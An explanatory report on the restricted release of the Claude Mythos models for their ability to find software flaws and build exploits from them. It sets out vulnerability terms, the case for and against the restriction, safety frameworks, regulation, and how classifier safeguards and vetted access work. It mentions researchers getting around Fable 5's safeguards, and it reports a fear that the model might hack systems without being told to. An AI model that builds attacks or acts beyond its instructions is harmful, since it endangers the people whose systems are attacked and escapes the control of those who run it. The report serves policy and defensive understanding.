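# Do AI-discovered software vulnerabilities justify restricting a model's release, and how is their severity assessed?

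## Software flaws, attacks and patches, and how access to Claude Mythos was limited

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, the kind of system that runs chatbots. The American company Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to a few dozen organisations, because the model could find security flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them. AI companies, governments and software maintainers have since argued over whether such flaws justify holding back the model that finds them. Much of that argument depends on a few terms from computer security.

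A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that someone could use to make it do what its owner does not allow, such as showing a private file or accepting a false password. Most mistakes in programs are not vulnerabilities. A button that prints the wrong date, for example, annoys people but does not help an intruder. A harmless mistake can become a vulnerability later. Mythos Preview found such a case in FFmpeg, a free program that many services use to handle video. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*).

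An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain an unauthorised effect. A vulnerability does not guarantee an exploit, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into one. Effects also vary. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. Maintainers, the people or companies responsible for a program, have since fixed these flaws.

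They did so with patches, which are changes to the software that remove a vulnerability. A patch protects users only once they install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. The name means that they have had zero days to prepare. An N-day is a vulnerability that has already been disclosed or patched, but that attackers can still exploit on systems whose owners have not updated them.

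A flaw that becomes public usually gets a record in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that dates from 1999. Each record has a short description of the flaw and an identifier made up of a year and a serial number, so that different organisations can be sure they mean the same flaw. Undisclosed flaws have no public record, and some disclosed ones never get one, so a count of CVEs leaves out some vulnerabilities.

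### The life of a flaw

Carrel, a program invented for this example, lets clinics send scanned letters to one another. In 2019 a volunteer adds a page that exports all of a patient's letters as one file, but forgets to make the page check for a login. Anyone who knows the page's address can now download the letters without a password. Carrel is open source, meaning anyone can read its code, but nobody reports the mistake for seven years.

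Someone who finds the page in 2021 and tells no one has a zero-day and could already use it in an attack. The maintainers don't know they need to write a patch, the clinics have had no warning, and the downloads look like ordinary traffic.

On 2 March 2026 a researcher notices the missing check, either by reading the code herself or by having an AI model read it. Carlini and colleagues put Mythos Preview and the program under test on a system cut off from the internet, then asked the model, in a paragraph of plain English, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and wrote a report with steps to reproduce whatever it found.

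The researcher privately tells Carrel's maintainers about the flaw and promises to publish nothing until they fix it or a deadline passes. This is called coordinated disclosure (Anthropic's limit is 90 days plus a further 45). The maintainers then triage the report, which means they reproduce the fault, judge its severity and decide what to do about it. Carrel's two maintainers both have other jobs, so the report waits three weeks.

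During those weeks the clinics are as exposed as before. Someone else may get hold of the report or find the flaw independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. Strictly speaking, the flaw stopped being a zero-day when the maintainers learned of it, though many people keep using the term until there is a patch.

On 30 March a maintainer adds the login check, which is one line. Carrel's code is public, so anyone who follows changes to it can see that the page had lacked a check and work out the flaw. The patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed, therefore starts two days before the maintainers announce anything.

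On 1 April they release version 4.2 with a notice urging everyone to update, and the flaw gets its CVE record. The notice has to include enough detail for clinics to judge how urgent the update is, but attackers read it too. The flaw is now an N-day. One clinic has automatic updates and gets the fix overnight. Another tests every update for a month first, because a bad one would stop its appointments. A third runs Carrel on a machine that a former contractor set up and everyone has forgotten. Attackers no longer need to discover the flaw themselves. They only need an exploit and a way to find clinics running the old version, so the third clinic may stay open to attack for years.

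An AI model could do the work of the researcher, the attacker or the maintainer who writes the patch. Many of the organisations with access to Mythos Preview now use it to write patches, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Carlini and colleagues did not train the model specifically for security. They report that its skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, and that the improvements that made it better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. A developer with such a model therefore has to decide who may use it and for what.

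### From GPT-2 to Mythos 5.2

AI companies had held models back before. In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user gave it, but published only a version about a twelfth of the full size. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Anyone could download the files for each published version and keep them. The restricted models of 2026 run on servers that the companies or their cloud partners control, so the companies can choose who uses them and change that choice later.

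OpenAI announced its own vetted-access programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* on 5 February 2026, two months before Mythos. The announcement came alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then OpenAI's most capable model for security work. OpenAI vets researchers and organisations and gives those it approves more access than the public gets. By June this included a less restricted version of GPT-5.5 for hunting bugs, studying malware and reverse-engineering attacks, as Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

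On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model a restricted release, making it available only to organisations it had chosen. The effort, named Project Glasswing, had twelve launch members: Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to eventually offer models of the same class to everyone, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most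 dangerous output. It meant to try those safeguards first on a less capable model.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 it had started with. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Many came from fields that had few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In the same announcement, it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

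A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic judged its safeguards sufficient and released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public as a safeguarded release, with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and send those about hacking and certain other subjects to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to those who already had Mythos Preview. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, remarked on how quickly Anthropic had changed its position, having considered no existing safeguard sufficient less than three months earlier.

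Both forms became unavailable within days. On 12 June, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either form, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

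Over the summer both companies looked for ways to reach more defenders. On 21 August Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a business customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer never gives the model instructions directly, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). By then OpenAI had divided its security project, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers and added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

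Later versions kept the June arrangement. Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing members into a level named Specialized Access. OpenAI followed on 5 November with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model it trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets. OpenAI first offered the model to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*.

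Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days later, again as one model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as open to all users and Mythos as open to organisations that apply through the verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. In April Anthropic had set a price of $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies bill) for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a lower price of $8 for the new model.

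### How bad a flaw is, and how dangerous a model is

In April Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. Two months earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the Preparedness Framework, its scheme for rating dangerous capabilities (Fortune, 2026). The two ratings are not interchangeable, because Anthropic's applies to software flaws and OpenAI's applies to a model.

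Severity is how much damage a flaw could do and under what conditions. A maintainer judging the flaw in Carrel would ask what an intruder gets from it (patients' letters) and what the intruder needs beforehand (a web address). The answers are the same whether a volunteer, a criminal or an AI model found the flaw.

The danger of releasing a model depends on who would use it and what they could already do without it. Relevant evidence includes the severity of the flaws the model has found, how often it turns flaws into working exploits, and whether older tools or rival models find the same flaws. The danger also depends on how well the model's safeguards prevent misuse and whether defenders using the model would install patches before attackers using it could attack.

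Carlini and colleagues did not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical, but they offered it as a sign of how far language models had come, because every human reviewer and every automated test had missed it for 16 years. A flaw can also be serious but easy to find. The missing check in Carrel could expose every patient at a clinic, and a careful student might have spotted it in an afternoon.

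## The case for restricting release

Anthropic gave its reasons for withholding Mythos Preview in several documents between 7 April and 22 May 2026. Put in order, they make an argument with five premises:

1. Finding and exploiting software flaws has become cheap.
2. Fixing flaws is still slow.
3. In spring 2026 no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model this capable.
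4. Other developers would soon have similar models, and some might release them without safeguards.
5. Defenders who got the model first could use the time to repair the most important software.

Anthropic concluded that defenders should have the model before everyone else, which is an argument for delaying wider release. Anthropic could have withheld the model permanently if nobody else could build one like it, but others could, so withholding it only affected who had these abilities first and for how long.

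### The evidence for each premise

At launch Anthropic wrote that the cost, effort and expertise required to find and exploit flaws had "all dropped dramatically". Carlini and colleagues reported that they ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. The second example matters more for a public release, because skilled attackers already exist and the fear is that unskilled ones will join them. But the engineers worked at an AI company, and a petty criminal might get less out of the same model.

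Anthropic reported that by May, people could not check, report and patch flaws as fast as Mythos Preview found them, and that some maintainers had asked for reports to come more slowly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) notes in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that even when a patch exists, hospitals and utilities often cannot take systems offline to install it. In one survey of 150 organisations that run industrial control equipment, only 15% installed patches monthly or more often. Slow repair is a reason to keep the model from attackers, but it also limits how much the model helps defenders. Flaws that Project Glasswing finds in volunteer-run software go to the same few maintainers, and Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview was adding to an overloaded system.

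Anthropic tied its decision most directly to safeguards. In its May update, it said it was not releasing such models because no company, itself included, could yet reliably prevent their severe misuse. This premise was also the quickest to change, since Fable 5 and its classifiers came out eighteen days later. In November, Anthropic postponed the release of a stronger model by six weeks because the company's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for it, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of the model, partly for fear that it might hack into systems without being told to. Safeguards that are adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for the next, so developers have to reassess them for each model.

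In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months of 22 May. IAPS thought China could have one by November 2026 or sooner. It based this date on an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, counted from Mythos Preview's launch date. The estimate covers AI ability in general, so it is a rough guide to hacking ability.

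The remaining claim is that defenders would make good use of the time. Carlini and colleagues argued from the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some feared that attackers would use them to find more flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzing is now a routine part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually favour defenders too, though attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. The precedent supports this long-run forecast better than it supports a restriction, because defenders gained the advantage even though anyone could download fuzzers such as AFL.

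Anthropic's *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) reports that, six months into Project Glasswing, partners had used their head start to find many flaws, but cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. The company responded with free scans for open-source projects and a programme for the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

### Why exploits worried Anthropic more than the number of flaws

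The launch announcement emphasised the thousands of flaws that Mythos Preview had found, but Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that what "concerned us most" was the model's ability to turn flaws into exploit primitives and combine those into a complete attack. A primitive is a small unauthorised ability, such as reading a piece of memory that should be off limits. It may do little harm alone, but an attacker can build on it. Nicholas Carlini made the same point in a launch video, describing exploits that the model had assembled from three, four or sometimes five flaws.

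Anthropic's earlier releases fit this account, since finding hundreds of flaws had evidently not been enough to keep a model from the public. Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.6 generally available in February 2026, although the model had found more than 500 flaws in open-source software, according to IAPS. When researchers asked it to build exploits unaided, it almost always failed, whereas Mythos Preview often succeeded. In May, Anthropic said that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws.

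The distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them affects how much people can learn about a model from severity ratings. Maintainers usually rate flaws one at a time, but an attacker can combine three flaws with modest ratings into an attack more serious than any of those ratings would suggest. Repairing one of the three stops that particular attack. A model that builds exploits is dangerous even if it never discovers a flaw, because it can use N-days (publicly known flaws) that system owners have left unpatched. Counting the new flaws it finds would miss that danger.

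Outside analysts disagreed about where the model had advanced most. IAPS read Anthropic's results as showing the biggest gain in discovering unknown flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* drew on about fifteen benchmarks and called the model a major advance in exploit development. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks but noted that AI models had already been improving quickly at these. If IAPS is right, the most urgent need is people who can check and patch the flaws that models find. If exploit development is the larger change, owners of unpatched systems are in more danger than before, even from publicly known flaws.

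### Who agreed, and with how much of it

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) backed the restriction on launch day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he believed Anthropic, largely because of what open-source maintainers had been reporting. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, had described a recent switch from worthless AI-written security reports to real ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on reports, many of them good. Willison also looked up the OpenBSD flaw, found the fix dated 25 March, and traced the surrounding code back 27 years.

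Willison's check confirms that the flaw was real and old. The maintainers' testimony is good evidence that AI had made flaws easier to find and that maintainers were struggling to keep up. It is weaker evidence for holding back Mythos Preview in particular, because they were describing the months before the launch, when few people outside Anthropic had the model. Most of the reports they received probably came from models that anyone could use. Willison went only as far as calling extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

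In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted the decision to restrict Mythos Preview with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, which he thought reasonable at the time but based on a general fear of the unknown. He wrote that releasing Mythos Preview would have given anyone with a credit card working attacks on "essentially all the software on Earth". Anthropic had claimed less, reporting flaws in every major operating system and web browser and in a range of other important software, but not an exploit for each flaw.

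IAPS supported limiting early access to defenders, but it questioned whether Anthropic had chosen the right ones. It noted that the launch members of Project Glasswing were mostly information technology companies and that large makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, did not appear to be among them. It recommended a similar programme for that equipment, run by US national laboratories with AI developers and manufacturers. It was also unsure how much of the $100 million in credits would reach the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

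In the essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie agreed with the decision but objected to how Anthropic had made it. They described the restriction as the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long wanted, and thought it sensible to give the makers of the most widely used software early access so they could patch before attackers caught up.

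Schneier and Lie's first main complaint was that the public could not judge the decision, because Anthropic had shown the model's successes without saying how often it raised false alarms. (Anthropic published figures on confirmed and rejected reports in May, a month after the essay appeared.) Their second was that the roughly fifty companies with access could not substitute for the whole research community. They expected the model to do worst, without expert help, on software unlike its training data, such as medical devices and regional banking systems. An attacker who knew such a system well could supply the missing expertise, while defenders with the same knowledge lacked access to the model. Schneier and Lie proposed giving access to academics and specialists in those fields.

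Both complaints reflected an objection to a private company deciding alone whose systems get protected first. Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits and for rules requiring companies to publish overall performance figures. Someone could accept all five of Anthropic's premises and still agree with Schneier and Lie on this point.

### What the companies' own rules required

Several AI developers have policies that set out which model abilities call for stronger precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If one of these policies had required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, the company would have had less discretion.

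The system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model, says the decision to restrict the model's release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes this line in reply to a pessimistic reading, on which the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. The commenter thinks Anthropic was dealing with one specific threat and did not consider the model dangerously powerful in general.

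Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, has four thresholds, none of which depends on the severity of software flaws. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns AI that could automate research, starting with research on AI itself. The changelog records no cyber threshold added or removed since April, so the version in force at the launch probably had none either.

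That version, 3.1, took effect on 2 April, five days before the announcement. It made clearer that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy does not require a pause. Anthropic described the change as a clarification prompted by readers' questions. The current text likewise allows the company to take precautions such as "refraining from training or deploying models" in circumstances the policy does not cover.

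The policy did require Anthropic to publish an explanation of how any model "significantly more capable" than its predecessors changed the company's published risk analysis, and the system card put Mythos Preview in that category. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company failed to do this on time. Even if the post is right, the lapse did not affect who could use the model.

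OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyber capabilities. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a model reaches "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing the model. The next level, "Critical", covers a model that can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the threshold if it can help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

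Of the three, only OpenAI's "Critical" level mentions the severity of flaws, and it depends on whether the model can build exploits for them. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns the severity of the resulting harm. Finding many high-severity flaws would not be enough to meet either company's threshold. A model that reaches a threshold is also not automatically withheld. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" and released it with safeguards.

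### Moving the decision to government

Anthropic therefore chose the restriction and could lift it at any time. Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). They are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three had become law by 4 December. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a law of this general kind. CyberScoop reported that he wrote in a November essay that he preferred blocking models that lack matching safeguards to limiting the computing power available for AI research.

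A regulator with such powers would need to decide how much testing to demand first. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., *Science*, 2026) addresses that question for the European Union. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them for large-scale risks. EU law also requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. A demand must be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would work equally well. And it must be balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

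Mougan and colleagues apply these conditions to a case in which someone uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source code. They compare three existing tests. HonestCyberEval shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws. It is cheap, and a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but passing is only weak evidence that it could. BountyBench is closer to security professionals' working conditions and includes a wider range of tasks, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym has the largest and most varied collection of flaws, so its results are the most reliable, but it appears to be the most expensive to run.

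None of the three is redundant, because each can provide some information with less burden than the other two. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could start with the least burdensome test and ask for a more burdensome one only if the first results point to higher risk. They offer no formula for deciding when the extra information is worth the extra burden, but they want researchers to inform that judgement by measuring both better.

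The article appeared on 19 February, about seven weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the model soon exposed a problem with the approach. Mougan and colleagues want tests sensitive enough to detect changes in a model's ability, and warn that a test models have already mastered gives little information. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public test of exploit building was hard enough for Mythos Preview when it was announced. A regulator working up from cheap tests to expensive ones would therefore have run out of tests when it most needed a result.

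Mougan and colleagues discuss when to require a test, not when to withhold a model, but their three conditions of suitability, necessity and balance are also useful for checking a restriction. Withholding Mythos Preview was suitable only if it made serious attacks less likely. Whether it was necessary depends mostly on safeguards, since a public model with effective classifiers might have given similar protection while disadvantaging ordinary users less. Judging the balance would require comparing the attacks prevented with the flaws that excluded defenders could have found and fixed. Anthropic's premises bear on all three conditions, and each premise could be wrong for a different reason.

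| Premise | What would weaken it | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws has become cheap | Many of the flaws are false alarms, minor, or unusable in a real attack | How the severity of a software flaw is scored; Whether AI-found flaws hold up when people check them; Whether AI can turn flaws into working attacks |
| Fixing flaws is still slow | Maintainers and users speed up as much as discovery has | Disclosure deadlines and the queue of unpatched flaws; The time between a published patch and its installation |
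| Safeguards were not strong enough | Classifiers could already have stopped most serious misuse | The case against restricting, and the case for release with safeguards |
| Similar models were coming | Attackers already had models that were nearly as good | The case against restricting, and the case for release with safeguards; How long a restriction can protect defenders |
| Defenders could use the time | Software has so many flaws that fixing some leaves attackers with plenty, or the head start is too short | Whether finding more flaws leaves attackers with fewer; How long a restriction can protect defenders |

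## The case against restricting, and the case for release with safeguards

Critics of the restriction argue that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, that other models could already do much of the same work, that too few defenders got access, and that a private company should not choose who gets it. A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest. Someone who opposes the restriction can also support safeguards. A developer can release a model to everyone and block dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

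### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger

Six days after the launch, the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer accused Anthropic of selling its product with a scare story. In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, published on flyingpenguin, he found that the 244-page system card had seven pages on cybersecurity, which gave no count of previously unknown flaws, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate. The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws appeared only in the launch announcement and a company blog post. None of the partners' launch statements named a flaw that the model had found for them. Ottenheimer also pointed out that the $100 million consisted of credits for the product Anthropic wanted those partners to endorse.

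He also pointed to test results that most of the press had overlooked. Mythos Preview had broken into simulated company networks with weak security and no active defences. It had failed against a simulated industrial control network and had found no new exploits in a properly configured, fully patched sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted code).

Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. It published counts of confirmed and rejected reports in May, and by October Project Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). That total doesn't distinguish serious flaws from minor ones. Ottenheimer had good reason to distrust the April figure, because Anthropic had extrapolated it from 198 manual reviews. But the failed tests are less reassuring than he suggests, because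 weak security appears to be common outside the laboratory, according to the survey of industrial operators that IAPS cited.

The accusation that the warnings are marketing is harder to settle, because a company can profit from a true warning. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, but that is weak evidence of sincerity because, as Axios observed, selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep hacking abilities from the public while still charging for them, at a time when both are considering a stock market listing.

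Better evidence comes from people who opposed restrictions. After the US government imposed its export controls in June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised a letter asking officials to lift them. Signatories included security leaders at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They had good reason to play down the models' abilities, but their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* describes the models as "quite good at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits".

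### What other models could already do

The signatories added that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at this. Many signatories used rival and open-source models every day to audit code and test defences by attacking them.

Aspen Digital (2026), a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, argues that restrictions will reduce risk less and less as open-weight models catch up, and that governments should instead help defenders get capable models. It also stresses the harness, the software that connects a model to tools, memory and a workspace so that it can carry out a long task. The engineer Niels Provos used a good harness to reproduce some of Mythos Preview's findings with older Claude models that anyone could buy. An attacker who can do the same has little need for the restricted model.

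This is a stronger objection than Ottenheimer's because it holds even if the danger is real. The main reply is that Anthropic worried more about the model's exploits than its discoveries, and reproducing the discoveries does not show that cheaper models can build the exploits. Building a good harness also takes expertise, whereas the restriction was meant to keep the model from people who have little. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model, still performed well below the latest restricted and commercial models on preliminary cyber tests.

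Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders must assume their adversaries already have frontier models, or earlier ones that are almost as powerful. That assumption is cautious when planning a hospital's defences, but incautious when deciding whether to release a model, because it makes the release look free of risk. A developer needs to estimate how much the new model would add to what attackers have.

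The objection also weakens the complaint about unequal access, because a maintainer without Mythos Preview has lost little if public models do nearly as well. A critic who makes both arguments has to show that the remaining difference matters more to defenders than to attackers. That may be true, since attackers need one usable flaw while defenders want to find as many as they can.

### Who was left out

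About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview when Anthropic released Fable 5. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* that a capability held by so few "barely moves the needle for the industry". Axios reported that organisations had by then spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A large security company can do that, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of code usually can't, even if thousands of other programs depend on it. Even after Anthropic expanded access in June, most of the world's hospitals and utilities were still waiting for others to supply patches.

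Anthropic's best answer is that one repair can protect many people. If a web browser's developers use the model to fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries with no member in the programme. By this reasoning, early access should go to whoever maintains the most widely shared software, and the launch list roughly follows that rule. But Google and the Linux Foundation will not scan a regional bank's own payment system. For software like that, which Schneier and Lie also worried about, the model would help only if the owner or a specialist had access to it.

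Small projects have gradually received more help. From the start, maintainers could apply for access through a separate open-source programme. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their code, and the free scans followed in October. Most of this help came four to six months into a head start that Anthropic had expected to be short.

Aspen Digital wants the US government to supply power companies, water systems and local authorities with a catalogue of suitable models and harnesses. It also warns that many defenders have never done vulnerability research and can't judge a model's findings. Without people to check the results, it expects such a programme to deliver "noise without signal". Giving Mythos Preview to ten thousand more organisations would therefore have addressed only part of the complaint about access, because they would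 still have needed people to sort through its reports.

### Who should decide

In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier goes furthest in objecting to Anthropic's authority. He argues that Anthropic will overlook things because its staff, money and expertise are limited. If it overlooks a flaw in the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, the people who suffer will have had no part in the decision. He does not think a democratic society should let a for-profit company make that decision.

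His argument applies to a public release as much as to a restriction. Releasing the model to everyone would also have been Anthropic's decision, and the victims of any attack would have had no more say in it. Only a different decision-maker, or the audits that he and Lie proposed, would answer his objection.

The June export controls give some idea of how a government might restrict AI models. They cut off defenders along with everyone else, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the security and technology industries. Peter Swire, a scholar of privacy law, told Scientific American that officials had used export controls when their real aim was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. He compared the episode to the early 1990s, when US rules treated encryption products as munitions.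 The Clinton administration loosened many of those controls later in the decade.

The letter's signatories disagreed about whether to regulate AI at all. If the government did regulate it, they wanted scientific evaluations, a democratic process for making the rules, time for companies to fix problems, and no more intervention than public safety required. The June order was sudden and had none of these features. It is a good argument against improvised controls, but weaker evidence of how a regulator with published rules would behave.

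The US government now has a role in decisions about release and access. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement under which companies show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and Anthropic now reviews applications for its highest level of access together with US officials. American voters may find this more legitimate than a company acting alone, but for a power company in Brazil, access now depends on a foreign government as well as a foreign company.

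### How Fable 5 screens requests

Keeping Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skill also kept the public from using it for ordinary work, which is one argument for releasing such models with safeguards instead. When Fable 5 came out, the payments company Stripe reported that the model had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day. A team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. Such work doesn't require exploits, so if a developer can separate the two kinds of request, it can block requests for exploits and still allow the ordinary work.

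Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers flagged requests, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened, on average, in under 5% of sessions. In Anthropic's own cyber evaluations, with the classifiers set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on the offensive tasks. Those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

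Requests are hard to classify when an attacker and a defender would word them the same way. Anthropic treats requests to build exploit chains as harmful and requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous, and its classifiers block both. They also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a wide margin, a classifier can misjudge a request slightly without letting a dangerous one through.

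Outside testing found the safeguards imperfect, and Anthropic doubts that any model's safeguards could be perfect. It therefore also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and checks stored conversations for signs of misuse. It aims to make misuse so slow and expensive that the company notices before anyone can do it on a large scale.

Fable 5's public release, though, does little to make the model available for security work. Boehm welcomed the release because everyone could now use a powerful model on their own code and infrastructure, but the classifiers passed exactly that sort of request to Opus 4.8. Four months later, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described the safeguards on its public models as blocking "most cyber work". A safeguarded release gives the public the model's other capabilities, but defenders who need its security skills still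 have to get access to them some other way.

### Vetted access

OpenAI and Anthropic both let defenders prove who they are in exchange for fewer blocked requests. Anthropic's scheme has had three levels since October, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming and triaging flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
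| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test a system, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks to test critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

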